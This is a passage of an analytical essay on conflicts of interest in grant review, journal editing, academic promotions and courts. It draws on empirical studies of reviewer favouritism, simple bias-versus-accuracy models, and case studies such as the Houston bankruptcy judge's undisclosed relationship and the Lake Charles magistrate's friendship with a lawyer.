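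Hu and Huang studied a relationship closer to a personal tie. They identified researchers who had worked on a grant with someone who later reviewed for the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Because the foundation rotates its panellists, they could compare how many grants a panellist's contacts won in years when the panellist was serving and years when they weren't. The contacts won 37% more grants in the years the panellist served, or about 11% more once Hu and Huang adjusted for differences between types of grant. After that adjustment, the increase was 18% for contacts who had shared several grants with the panellist and 8% for those who had shared one. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but a shared grant is still a professional tie, and many of the contacts were the panellist's colleagues.

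The Swiss National Science Foundation used to let applicants suggest their own reviewers. Staff rejected anyone who had applied in the same round, published with the applicant in the past five years or worked at the same institution, but these checks would not detect a friendship. In *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020) analysed 38,250 reviews and found that the applicants' nominees still gave scores 0.49 points higher, on a six-point scale, than other reviewers did. Some applicants may have nominated friends, but others will have nominated people who like their kind of research, and the data can't separate the two. The foundation has since stopped letting applicants nominate reviewers.

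None of these datasets directly records friendships, romances or shared homes, so the closest evidence is what people report. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* describes interviews with 98 reviewers and applicants for French clinical research grants, 28 of whom had experienced or suspected "rivalry or cronyism", a category that covers both friends and enemies.

### Why connected applicants do well without their connection

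Panel members may favour one another's contacts because they expect the same treatment later. Members who serve together for years have many chances to return a favour, such as when a colleague's former student applies. If this explains the bonus those contacts receive, sending the conflicted member out of the room achieves little. A funder would do better to use reviewers who don't serve with that member, as NIH does when members themselves apply.

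Rotating reviewers should help too, but it does not seem to be enough to end favouritism. Connected researchers still did better at China's foundation, even though it doesn't let anyone review the same type of grant in the same department for more than two years in a row and settles the list of panellists only days before they meet.

Reviewers can also favour a colleague's contact without expecting anything in return. They may respect the colleague and treat the tie as a recommendation, or they may dread having dinner with her after turning down her student. Both motives depend on knowing about the tie, which reviewers learn of when she recuses herself by leaving the room just before that application is discussed.

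It would help here too if reviewers wrote down their scores before the discussion and an administrator announced ties only after the scores were in. Members would report their ties only to the administrator, who would quietly assign those files to others. The software would lock everyone's scores before the announcement, and anyone who wanted to change one would have to give a written reason. This would also hinder the trading of favours, since reviewers can't return a favour without knowing whom to help. The procedure would take very little effort, but none of these studies tested it, and it would work less well in a field where half the panel already know who is friends with whom.

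Connected applicants may also be better in ways that the researchers' controls miss. Wennerås and Wold's best model explained 47% of the variation in competence scores, so reviewers may have noticed qualities that publication counts don't measure. Wennerås and Wold considered this objection and noted that affiliated applicants did have stronger publication records on average, but that the bonus remained after controlling for them. That is good evidence that the bonus doesn't just reflect stronger publication records. It doesn't rule out that affiliated applicants were better scientists in some way that their publications didn't yet show, which is quite possible for people within five years of their doctorate.

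Decisions about whether to apply can create a similar problem. *Connections and Applicants' Self-Selection* uses national evaluations of Italian academics, in which officials drew the committees at random. Researchers were less likely to apply when the committee included a colleague or co-author. Perhaps their contacts gave them a realistic idea of the standard, and the weaker researchers stayed away. The connected researchers who did apply would then be stronger than average and would have earned part of their apparent advantage.

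Connected researchers' publications suggest that they are not better overall. Hu and Huang found that, after winning a grant, connected researchers published 9% fewer first-author papers than unconnected winners, and that those papers received 15% fewer citations. Mom and colleagues compared successful life scientists who had a nearby panellist with the best of the rejected applicants, and found that the rejected group had 1.7 times as many highly cited papers. This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it sounds, because the researchers had picked the rejected group for its strong performance. The successful group also did better at publishing in prestigious journals. A later version of the analysis, *Do interests affect grant application success?* (2022), concludes more cautiously that the pattern could be bias or good researchers gravitating to one another, depending on how one defines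 the best researchers.

A better method is to compare different reviewers' scores for the same proposal, which holds the proposal's quality constant. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026) did this for 37,073 ERC applications in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, adjusting for how generous each reviewer generally was. In the first round, reviewers who shared both citizenship and a country of work with the applicant scored the project 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale. The gap remained after controlling for past co-authorship and for similarity between the proposal and the reviewer's own papers.

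Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub also checked whether those reviewers were simply better informed. Better information should produce more very low scores as well as more very high ones, but these reviewers gave more high scores and no more low ones. Nationality is a very different tie from friendship, and the reviewers were free to score, so the study doesn't test recusal. It does show that a tie can raise scores when the quality of the proposal is the same.

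Recusal could also raise an application's score without any favouritism. The member who leaves is often the panel's closest expert on the application, and some research that Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub cite suggests that experts grade more strictly. Removing a strict grader would raise the average and deprive the panel of that person's knowledge. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Canadian researchers still found a bonus after adjusting for the expertise of the two main reviewers.

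If connected applicants really are better, stricter recusal would cost money and gain nothing. A funder could test this by sending a sample of conflicted applications to two panels, one that includes the connected member's colleagues and one whose reviewers don't know about the tie. It would also need to send both panels some unconnected applications, in case one panel is stricter. If connected applicants have a similar advantage over unconnected ones with both panels, they probably deserve their scores, but if the advantage appears only with the colleagues, favouritism is the likelier explanation.

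Funders that lock scores before announcing conflicts could check for favouritism more easily, by seeing whether scores for connected applicants rise after the announcement. Either check requires the funder to keep individual scores and let someone analyse them. Wennerås and Wold report no large-scale departures from the Swedish committees after the court opened the scores to everyone, which is some evidence against the worry funders may have that reviewers would refuse to serve if outsiders could see their scores.

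## When the people who know most are the people with ties

Recusal often removes the person who understands the application best. A grantmaker who has known an applicant for ten years may know that she abandoned her last two projects, or that her dull proposals usually lead to excellent work, while a stranger with the same file has to guess. The Long-Term Future Fund has debated the trade-off between this knowledge and the risk of favouritism in its own grantmaking, and economists have tried to measure how much more accurate connected evaluators are and how much they favour their connections.

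Like most research on recusal, these studies measure professional closeness by recording who cites whom, who has written papers together and who has worked in the same department. They don't measure romances or shared homes, which limits what they can show about personal ties. Co-authors learn about each other's work and grow fond of each other by working together, but two flatmates in different fields may be just as fond of each other and know nothing about each other's research.

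### Better informed and more biased

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the design in more detail. In that draft, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them. Li counted an applicant and a reviewer as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years.

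Good scientists get cited more, so comparing related and unrelated applicants directly would mislead. To get around this, Li used the difference between "permanent" members of NIH committees, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar publication records, but the permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

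Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Researchers often apply to NIH with nearly finished work and publish it even if they get no money. Li therefore matched the titles of applications to papers that came out too soon for a grant to have affected them, and counted those papers' citations.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Li attributed 0.5 points of that increase to bias, about the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But the committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when a permanent member knew the area, so a weak applicant could be worse off with a reviewer who knew the work. An extra 100 future citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants related to a permanent member, and by 0.67 points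 for comparable unrelated applicants.

On balance, the reviewers' knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding closely related reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. Some funders might accept that small loss for the sake of fairness. Bias may also do harm that the 3% leaves out. In an interview with Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li suggests that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications.

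*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research* (2016) cites a blinded experiment as part of the evidence that experts grade more strictly. Some of the favour in ordinary review may therefore come from knowing who the applicant is.

### Reviewers and editors who know the authors

Grant reviewers have to predict how a project will turn out, and inside knowledge helps. It should matter less for a finished paper, which is supposed to contain everything a reviewer needs. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) looked at 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, which asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. The journal accepts about 70% of submissions, so authors hardly compete for space.

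The researchers measured closeness in steps. A reviewer who had written a paper with an author was one step away, and a co-author's co-author was two. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, each step closer added about 0.11 points to the score, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). From their model, the researchers predict that former co-authors recommend rejection 7.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for reviewers three or more steps away.

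Nepotism probably doesn't explain all of this. Reviewers two steps away in the co-author network were still kinder than those further off, although few people gain much by helping a co-author's co-author. Teplitskiy and colleagues think reviewers were favouring their own school of thought, since people who share assumptions about methods tend to write together. If so, excluding co-authors as reviewers leaves part of the bias in place, and journals also need reviewers from different professional networks. The study had no independent measure of validity, so its results don't show whether close reviewers were too kind or distant ones too harsh.

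The best-known result on journal editors is reassuring. In *Networks and productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014) studied more than 50,000 articles from 30 economics and finance journals. While someone edited a journal, colleagues at the same university published about twice as many papers in it as in other years. The increase largely disappeared the year after the editor left, and it did not occur at other journals. In the researchers' 2012 draft, the colleagues' papers also received 10–20% more citations than comparable papers in the same journal and year. The researchers concluded that editors were using what they knew about colleagues to pick better papers.

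That conclusion now looks doubtful. Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, pointed out that the count of colleagues' papers included the editors' own. In their data on 106 economics journals, board members had written or co-written 73% of a department's extra papers. In a 28-journal sample nearly identical to the original one, the share was close to 100%. Papers without a board member as an author rose by only about 11%. Ductor and Visser found no sign that editors discovered good papers by colleagues that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Single-authored papers that members published in their journal while on the board also received about 23% fewer citations than those they published there while off it.

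Both of those studies cover only published papers, so a connected author's success might just reflect more submissions. *Clubs and Networks in Economic Reviewing* (Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2023) also includes rejected papers, covering nearly 8,000 submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources* between 2007 and 2018. Editors there reject about two thirds of papers without sending them to reviewers. Authors from the editor's doctoral programme were 5.2 percentage points more likely to have their papers sent to reviewers, and those who shared a research programme with the editor at the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, were 12.2 points more likely. Reviewers were almost 10 points more likely to recommend a paper by their own co-author than one by someone with no close connection to them.

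Papers by authors close to the editor received fewer citations than other papers the same editor accepted. Papers by authors close to the reviewers received slightly more, though that result is only marginally significant. This could mean that closeness to the decision-maker does more harm than closeness to advisers.

### Close ties and weak ties

Between 2002 and 2006, academics in Spain who wanted to become associate or full professors at a public university had to pass a national examination. Officials chose the seven examiners by lottery, so chance determined whether a candidate faced a friend or a stranger. This made the system close to an experiment on the effects of personal ties. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) covers 967 of these examinations, which attracted about 31,750 applications.

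| Who the lottery put on the committee | Rise in the candidate's chance of promotion | Research record of those promoted, compared with others promoted |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's thesis adviser or a co-author | 78% | Worse before and after the examination |
| A colleague from the same university | 35% | Worse before and after the examination |
| A weaker tie, such as someone who had examined the candidate's thesis | 19% | Better afterwards |

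Zinovyeva and Bagues draw the same distinction in the published version, from 2015. They conclude that bias outweighed any gain in information when examiners were a candidate's advisers, co-authors or colleagues, but that weaker ties may have improved the choice of candidates. Advisers might have known about merits that a publication list doesn't show, such as a willingness to help colleagues. The researchers doubt that this explains such a large advantage, because eligible examiners who answered a survey rated publications as the most important factor in promotion.

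Spanish law did require examiners to abstain if they were related to a candidate or had a well-known friendship or enmity with one. The lottery assigned 832 professors to judge their own doctoral students, and only 22 of them resigned, roughly the same rate as among examiners in general. The results therefore show the effect of close ties when almost nobody recuses themselves.

*Promotion through Connections* (Bramoullé and Huremović, 2017) distinguishes favours from information without using data on candidates' later careers. If examiners know something extra about connected candidates, it will help some and hurt others, so these candidates' visible records will predict their results less well. But favours lower the bar for connected candidates, whatever the examiners know about them.

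In the 2024 version of the paper, Bramoullé and Huremović applied this method to the Spanish data and found that connections carried information about candidates for associate professor. For full professors, they found strong favours and no information. In Italy, they found favours at both levels, with only weak signs of information about the junior candidates. Among provincial leaders in China, the whole advantage came from favours. In the first version, they also separated close ties from weak ones in Spain and found that favours outweighed information for close ties, even among the junior candidates.

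A jury understandably has less to learn from a candidate's friend when the candidate has a 20-year record. This suggests that inside knowledge is most valuable to a funder when the applicant is new and has published little. It adds less for an established applicant, who is also likely to have more friends on the panel.

### How much bias is worth accepting

A simple model shows when a biased insider is still the better judge. Suppose each application has a true quality, and each reviewer's score misses it by some amount. An outsider's errors average out to zero and have a spread, or standard deviation, of s_o. An insider's errors have a smaller spread, s_i, but the insider also adds a bias, b, to the scores of friends. Statisticians usually measure total error by adding the square of the bias to the square of the spread. By that measure, the insider judges friends more accurately than the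 outsider does when

b² + s_i² < s_o²

If s_o is 1 and s_i is 0.6, the insider's random errors contribute 0.36 to total error, so the insider is more accurate as long as b² is below 0.64, which means b is below 0.8. With a bias of 0.5, for example, the insider's total error is 0.61, compared with 1 for the outsider.

That insider is still unfair to applicants who aren't friends. If two applicants are equally good and one is the insider's friend, an outsider is as likely to prefer one as the other. But if the insider knows both applicants' work equally well and the insider's errors follow a bell curve, the friend scores higher about 72% of the time. The other applicant would have to be half a point better to have an even chance. The insider's bias hurts the same people in every round, whereas an outsider's larger mistakes hurt different people each time.

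The calculation changes for panels, because averaging several scores shrinks random errors but not a bias that everyone shares. If one insider joins four outsiders, the limit on b is still 0.8. If all five members are insiders with the same friend, the limit falls to about 0.36, because the independent errors of five outsiders would largely have cancelled out.

None of these studies measured b for a friendship. At PLOS ONE, former co-authors scored manuscripts about 0.23 points higher than the most distant reviewers did, which is roughly a quarter of the spread in first-round scores. That bias may be tolerable, but the limit of 0.8 depends on how much more accurate the co-authors were, which the study didn't measure. For a spouse, b could be far larger. Someone who knows a partner well but not the partner's field may also have an s_i no smaller than a stranger's, in which case any bias makes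 them the worse judge.

### How often a panel runs out of people

Losing a well-informed member matters less if several others can take over. Suppose a panel has five members, and each has an independent 15% chance of a tie to any given applicant. The chance that nobody has a tie is 0.85^5, or 44%, so at least one member has a tie in 56% of applications. But only 0.2% of applications leave fewer than two members free to judge. In a round of 200 applications, someone would have to step aside for about 111, but the panel would probably always have someone left to judge.

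Ties in a small field are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Suppose instead that 30% of applicants are well connected and have a 50% chance of a tie with each member, while the other 70% have no ties. The average chance of a tie is still 15%. Only 29% of applications have a conflict with at least one member, but 5.6% leave at most one member free, which is about 11 applications in a round of 200. If the funder requires at least three free members, 15% of applications fall short, compared with 2.7% when the ties are independent.

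A funder would do better to count how many members remain for each application than to count only recusals, which would make the second field's problem look like the smaller one. It would also do better to arrange reserves before the round begins. If it can call on ten people instead of five, and ties are clustered in the same way, the share of applications with fewer than three members remaining falls from 15% to 1.6%. Spain's lottery drew a reserve committee of seven for each examination, though so few examiners stepped aside that it was rarely needed.

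### What to do when nobody suitable is free

Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict of interest may hear a case if no judge without one is available. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over laws that had cancelled their pay rises. Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had a stake in the outcome, but the justices decided the case because the plaintiffs would otherwise have had no court to go to. The ABA's commentary on its Model Code gives the example of an urgent hearing for which only one judge is available. That judge must disclose the conflict and make reasonable efforts to transfer the case to another judge as soon as practicable.

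Funders should rarely need this rule. Every federal judge shared the conflict over pay, but a funder can usually find somebody who isn't friends with a particular applicant. It can also generally wait a month while it looks for another reviewer, because nobody is entitled to a grant the way a litigant is entitled to a ruling. It should be suspicious of the claim that only the applicant's friend understands the work, since the friend will find that claim easy to believe.

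The obvious alternative is to use outside reviewers. They remove the bias but make larger random errors, which a funder can reduce by asking several people. In the model, the average of three independent outsiders has a spread of 0.58, slightly better than a single unbiased insider. This works only if the outsiders make different mistakes, which they won't if they all misunderstand the same method. The PLOS ONE results also leave open the possibility that distant reviewers are too hard on unfamiliar schools of thought. The Spanish results suggest looking for acquaintances of the applicant rather than strangers, since weak ties seem to bring some knowledge with less favouritism.

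Two funders could also form reciprocal panels, each judging the applications on which the other has too many conflicts. This would preserve more expertise than a search for outsiders, provided that the two staffs have few friends in common. Otherwise, an applicant may have friends on both panels. A standing exchange gives each funder a reason to please the other, and trading favours may be one reason why favouritism survives recusal. Three funders could weaken that incentive by passing applications round in a ring, so that no two judge each other's. The funders would still have to agree on what they are looking for, because a partner with different priorities may reject a project that the first funder would rightly have wanted. None of the studies above tests such an arrangement.

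Some panels drop the highest and lowest scores and average the rest. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (2026) examines this practice as a remedy for favouritism. Trimming can remove one friend's inflated score, but if two members of a five-person panel are friends of the applicant, one inflated score still counts. Trimming can also discard the low score of the only member who spotted a fatal flaw.

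A conflicted expert can instead give the panel written information and take no part in the vote. Li's 2013 draft includes a model of a similar arrangement, in which a committee relies on a reviewer who knows more than it does but gains personally if the project is funded. Suppose the expert can see a project's quality, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The committee cannot see it and has another use for the money that is worth 7. An expert with a bias of 2 will recommend every project above 5. Those projects average 7.5, so the committee still does better by following the advice, even though it funds some projects it shouldn't. With a bias of 3, the recommended projects average exactly 7. With any larger bias, the committee should ignore the recommendation.

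Those limits apply to a bare recommendation, which the committee cannot check, unlike a statement that the applicant delivered her last two projects late or that her main dataset contains a known error. A friend could still leave out awkward facts, so an administrator should ask specific questions, including some about weaknesses, and pass on the answers without any overall verdict. For most friendships, these answers and two or three outside reviewers would together keep much of the useful knowledge without giving the friend a vote. A spouse's answers are probably worth having only where someone else can verify them.

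## What happened when hidden relationships came out

In two recent US cases, federal judges did not fully disclose a close relationship with a lawyer to the parties in the case. One hid a romance and a shared home, and the other mentioned only a small part of a long family friendship. At the Bank of England, a senior official failed to declare where her brother worked.

| | Houston bankruptcy court | Lake Charles port case | Bank of England |
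|---|---|---|---|
| The tie | The judge lived with a partner in a law firm that appeared before him | The judge and one side's lead lawyer had been family friends for nearly 40 years | The official's brother worked for Barclays |
| What the official disclosed | Nothing | The lawyer's daughter was the judge's clerk | Nothing formal until Parliament examined her promotion |
| How the tie came out | An anonymous letter, then a search of property records | A search of Facebook by the losing side | Parliament's questions |
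| Who bore the cost | The judge resigned, and the firm agreed to pay millions | The winning company lost its award | The official resigned |
| What the rule failed to catch | The colleague who ruled on recusal didn't have the facts | Nobody checked whether the disclosure was complete | The Bank relied on staff to declare their relatives' jobs |

### The judge and the law firm partner

David Jones was the chief bankruptcy judge in Houston. According to the Texas Observer's *Rules of the Robe* (2025), he handled 11% of the country's large corporate bankruptcies, more than any other judge. Elizabeth Freeman had been his law clerk and then became a partner at Jackson Walker, a Texas firm that often appeared in his court. The Fifth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, stated in a misconduct complaint that the two appeared to have lived together since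 about 2017. Jones approved the firm's fees in many cases without telling the parties about the relationship.

When the relationship became public in October 2023, Jones argued that he had done enough by agreeing with Freeman that she would never appear in his courtroom, according to the ABA Journal's *Texas bankruptcy judge questioned over relationship with local lawyer*. He said he had no duty to disclose the relationship because they weren't married and he gained nothing from her work. In *‘Reminds Me of the Facebook Relationship Status — It’s Complicated’* (Curriden, 2023), he also said that they never shared money or discussed work at home, and that announcing the relationship might have led people to hire Jackson Walker because of it.

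That last worry is reasonable, since disclosing a tie to a judge also tells potential clients about it. But recusal would have solved the problem, because nobody hires a firm for its influence over a judge who never hears its cases.

The rest of the defence is weak. The commentary to the judges' code treats a live-in partner like a spouse, so it made little difference that the couple were unmarried. Freeman could also benefit from Jones's decisions without appearing in court. The Fifth Circuit complaint argued that, as a partner in her law firm, she had probably gained from the fees he approved, some of which were for her own work.

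The complaint also described conduct outside the courtroom. Jones had apparently mediated a dispute in which Freeman represented one of the parties, approved a fee application from the firm Freeman founded after leaving Jackson Walker, and recommended her for a court committee. An agreement that Freeman would not appear before Jones did not cover any of this conduct.

### A letter, a colleague and a property search

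Michael Van Deelen, a retiree without a lawyer, owned shares in a construction company whose bankruptcy Jones was handling. In March 2021 he received an anonymous letter about the relationship and asked Jones to step aside. Jones passed the request to a fellow bankruptcy judge, Marvin Isgur. According to Today's General Counsel's *Fifth Circuit Opens Ethics Probe As Bankruptcy Judge Resigns*, Isgur refused it because the letter was the only evidence. A district judge rejected Van Deelen's appeal.

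A colleague, Isgur, decided whether Jones should be recused, which is what critics of judges ruling on their own recusal usually want, but it made no difference. According to the Fifth Circuit complaint, Jones had not told Isgur the facts, and Isgur was apparently unaware of the relationship. Curriden describes Isgur as Jones's best friend and mentor, so he would have been a poor choice of reviewer even if he had known. A litigant later accused a judge of knowing about the relationship and failing to report it. The circuit's judicial council cleared that judge, whose description matched Isgur's, according to Octus' *Fifth Circuit Judicial Council Clears Judge Isgur of Judicial Misconduct Allegations*.

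Two years after the letter, Van Deelen signed up for a cheap background-check service, at first to help a friend vet prospective dates. He searched for Freeman's name and found that she and Jones had bought a house together in 2017. He sued Jones on 4 October 2023, and the press reported the story within days. Jones submitted his resignation on 16 October.

Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Bankruptcy Judge Case Manager Says He Knew of Lawyer Romance* reports that Jones's case manager, who was also his friend, later testified that he had already known about the romance. The Texas Observer cites press reports that many others in legal circles knew too. But according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who polices bankruptcy cases in the region, swore that to the best of his knowledge nobody in his office had known before the press did.

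Jackson Walker also received the anonymous letter. The firm questioned Freeman in March 2021 and says she denied any current relationship. It consulted outside ethics lawyers and told her not to work on cases before Jones. The ABA Journal's *Partner denied any current relationship with bankruptcy judge, Jackson Walker firm says* reports that "a credible third party" told the firm in 2022 that her denial might be false. The firm still told the court nothing. Keeping Freeman off the cases was a form of screening, but the parties could not object to it because they did not know about it.

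That year Jones offered one of the firm's lawyers a draft disclosure, which the firm declined to use. It called Freeman his former law clerk and mentioned a "close personal relationship", but left out the romance and the house, according to Above the Law's *Former judge gets combative when pressed on his romantic relationship* (2025). Disclosing a category instead of details is a workable way to protect privacy only if everyone knows what the category includes. In New York, "close personal relationship" would have named the state's strictest category, but in Houston the phrase had no fixed meaning, so readers might have pictured two colleagues who had stayed friends.

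The ABA Journal's *Law firm of bankruptcy judge's girlfriend did not make standard disclosure* reports that Reuters found at least 27 cases in which Jackson Walker did not disclose whether it had checked for connections between its lawyers and judges. A clerk who knew nothing about the romance could have noticed the missing disclosure and asked for it.

### Who paid in Houston

Jones's resignation ended the misconduct inquiry, because the federal disciplinary procedure covers only serving judges. The Judicial Council for the Fifth Circuit's *Complaint Identified by the Chief Judge of the Fifth Circuit* records this outcome. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let such investigations continue after a judge leaves. In 2024 Jones's successor, Eduardo Rodriguez, ordered Jones to take ethics training, but only because Jones had given the firm's lawyers a private interview when he should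 have been answering questions under oath.

Alia Moses, the chief district judge, initially dismissed Van Deelen's lawsuit but gave him 30 days to amend it. In the same ruling, she found that the relationship had presented "a glaring appearance of impropriety", according to The Texas Lawbook.

The firm, Jackson Walker, faced the largest penalty. The US Trustee first tried to recover about $13 million in fees from 26 cases, arguing that the firm had breached its duty to disclose the relationship. By July 2025 the challenge covered more than $23 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Bankruptcy Unit Fights Jury Trial in Jackson Walker Fee Suit* (2025).

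In August 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle for $15 million. Thomas, in *UST, Jackson Walker Reach $15M Deal to Resolve Agency’s Fee Claw Back*, sets out the terms:

- Jackson Walker does not admit fault, but acknowledges that it never disclosed the relationship and "could have approached this matter differently".
- An independent reviewer will examine the firm's disclosure practices and its changes to how it screens for conflicts, and will file a full report with the court.
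- The Trustee will publish the facts found in the investigation.
- The Trustee can seek more if it turns out that the firm left out important facts showing that a member of its management committee knew about the relationship.

The last term is clever because it gives a firm a continuing reason to tell the truth. A firm that settles cheaply by hiding what its managers knew could lose the settlement's protection.

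The settlement needs a court's approval. Moses had not given it by 22 October 2026, and a trial was still due in January, according to *Domare bodde med advokat* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report that draws on Reuters. Rodriguez had just sent her a 57-page report in which he concluded that the Trustee could pursue the fees even if the firm's former clients did not. He reasoned that professional misconduct should not escape scrutiny just because a bankrupt company's estate chooses not to act. The firm had already dropped its objection on this point, and the report is only a recommendation to Moses.

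Some former clients have settled separately. In July 2026, Rodriguez recommended approving nine such agreements, worth $4.79 million in total, including $1.4 million for the estate of the retailer J.C. Penney, according to Law360's *Jackson Walker Settlements Over Judge Romance Get Greenlit*. Moses had earlier paused a group of private settlements, which she called attempts to "circumvent the process", as Bloomberg Law's *Jackson Walker Denied Jury Trial in DOJ Romance Scandal Suit* reports. Clients who want money quickly may settle before anyone has established what happened.

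It is unclear whether the relationship changed any of Jones's rulings. One Houston lawyer told Curriden that he didn't know anybody who had accused Jones of playing favourites. But Moses said at a hearing in May 2025 that there was "no doubt" the firm had colluded with Jones, though Thomas reports that she also suggested it repay only half of the disputed fees. Proving that a judge would have approved a smaller fee for a stranger's firm would be close to impossible, but the Trustee's claim avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns the failure to disclose.

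### The forty-year friendship in Lake Charles

Magistrate judges do much of the routine work of US federal trial courts. They lack the life tenure that the Constitution gives district judges, so they can try a civil lawsuit only if both sides consent. In 2017 the company IFG Port Holdings and the port authority of Lake Charles, Louisiana, agreed to let Magistrate Judge Kathleen Kay try their dispute over who should have obtained a dredging permit.

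Kay had told the parties that her law clerk was the daughter of William Monk, IFG's lead lawyer, and that the clerk would stay away from the case. She did not tell them that Monk had been a groomsman at her wedding, or that she had officiated at the wedding of another of his daughters three months before the lawsuit began. Higginson (2023) gives these facts in *IFG Port Holdings, L.L.C. v. Lake Charles Harbor & Terminal District*, the port's first appeal. The families also had dinner together, their sons were close friends, and the Monks had once taken Kay's son on holiday.

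After a 20-day trial, Kay ruled for IFG and awarded it $124,531,652, most of it in tripled damages. The port's lawyers then began looking into her. The wives of two of them found photographs of the weddings on her public Facebook page.

A district judge at first refused to undo the parties' agreement to have Kay try the case. The appeals court sent the dispute back for fact-finding, and after a three-day hearing the district court decided that the port had not validly consented. On 8 September 2026 the appeals court upheld that decision 2–1, so IFG lost its award more than ten years after suing.

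The majority opinion in *IFG Port Holdings, L.L.C. v. Lake Charles Harbor & Terminal District* (Graves, 2026) depends on what the port knew. A party that accepts a magistrate judge gives up its constitutional right to a judge with life tenure. The majority compared this with pleading guilty, where defendants must understand what they are giving up. The majority therefore required the port to have actual knowledge of "the nature and extent" of the friendship. IFG had argued for constructive knowledge, under which the court would treat the port as knowing whatever a careful party would have discovered.

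In ordinary recusal disputes in the same court, a party can lose the right to object if it should have known about a ground for recusal and didn't raise it in time. The stricter test protects the constitutional right. Under that test, a friendship that would not require recusal can still undermine the parties' consent if the judge conceals it.

The majority thought Kay's disclosure might have been misleading as well as incomplete. By mentioning the clerk, she implied that there was nothing else to disclose. A lawyer who hears a judge volunteer a small connection has less reason to ask about a larger one.

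### What the dissent gets right

Judge Andrew Oldham, who dissented, thought these relationships were ordinary in a small legal community, and he pointed out that the port's side also had several ties to Kay. Rick Norman, one of the port's lawyers, had worked at the same firm as Kay and had chaired the panel that recommended her appointment. His son had done an externship in her chambers. Lawyers on both sides received invitations to the wedding at which Kay officiated, and Norman's wife co-hosted a party beforehand. Oldham argued that if Kay's friendship with Monk was improper, her relationship with Norman was too.

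The port's emails also suggest that it cared more about losing than about the friendship. During the trial, Norman wrote that if Kay ruled against them, they might "take the gloves off" and ask for a new one. After seeing the photographs, he wrote that he saw no grounds for recusal. His wife, who knew both families, said that Kay and Monk were not close friends.

Oldham worried mainly that an actual-knowledge rule gives parties no incentive to ask questions before a trial. A party can wait for the result and, if it loses, search the judge's private life for a reason to start again. Magistrate and bankruptcy judges usually come from the local bar, so such a search will often find something. He also wondered how the winning side could prove what its opponent had known.

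The objection about incentives is strong, but IFG's rule has a similar problem. Under that rule, parties who fail to discover a friendship lose their rights, so careful lawyers will search each judge's private life before trial. The majority did not want parties to have to "pore through" a judge's affairs to protect a constitutional right. Fuller disclosure by the judge would greatly reduce the need for either search. It would also answer Oldham's question about proof, because a judge can describe the relationship in writing and have the parties sign that they have read it.

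Oldham's argument about what the port's lawyers knew is harder to answer. It is hard to believe that lawyers who moved in the same circles as Kay and Monk had no idea the two were friendly. But they could have known about a wedding without knowing about the dinners, the holiday and the messages. The district court held the hearing and did not believe Kay's and Monk's attempts to play down their relationship, so the majority deferred to its findings.

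IFG lost its award because of what the judge had not disclosed, and the ruling did not penalize her. Monk also knew about the friendship and could have raised it before the trial. The ABA's 2026 opinion on lawyers' duty to disclose such ties came much too late for this case, but it gives lawyers in Monk's position a reason to speak up, as does the risk that their clients may lose their awards.

### A brother at Barclays

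Charlotte Hogg became chief operating officer of the Bank of England in 2013, and in early 2017 the Bank promoted her to deputy governor. Her brother held a senior job at Barclays, which the Bank regulates. The Bank's code of conduct, which she had helped to write, required staff to declare such ties, but she had not formally declared this one.

The omission emerged when the House of Commons Treasury Committee examined her promotion. She had told the committee that she complied with the Bank's codes, and later had to correct that statement. In March 2017 the committee concluded that she fell short of the standard required of a deputy governor, and she resigned the same day. Mark Carney, the governor, said publicly that he regretted her decision.

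This tie was much weaker than the one in Houston, and a one-line declaration would probably have been enough. The rule for US financial regulators might not have required one, because its list leaves out a sibling's employer. A US official in her position would have had to notice the problem under the general test. The Bank had the better rule, but it seems to have had no check that would have caught the omission sooner.

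### Penalties in funding and publishing

In 1995 the European Commission, a research funder, hired a dentist as a visiting scientist. He was a close acquaintance of Edith Cresson, the commissioner responsible for research, and was too old for a post in her private office. The Commission kept him on for longer than its rules allowed. In 1999 a committee of independent experts criticised the appointment as favouritism, in a report that led the entire Commission to resign. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that Cresson had breached her obligations, but let her keep her pension because it considered the ruling itself a sufficient penalty. The case concerned a job rather than a grant, but a grantmaker who funds a friend's salary does something fairly similar.

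Copernicus Publications shut down the journal *Pattern Recognition in Physics* in January 2014. It said that the editors had chosen reviewers "on a nepotistic basis", which may have meant professional allies rather than friends or relatives. The publisher had also objected to a special issue that cast doubt on forecasts of global warming, so favouritism may not have been its only reason. Closing a journal also affects authors who had no part in choosing the reviewers, whereas the milder penalties that AIS proposes are easier to direct at the person responsible.

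### Detection by outsiders, and penalties that miss

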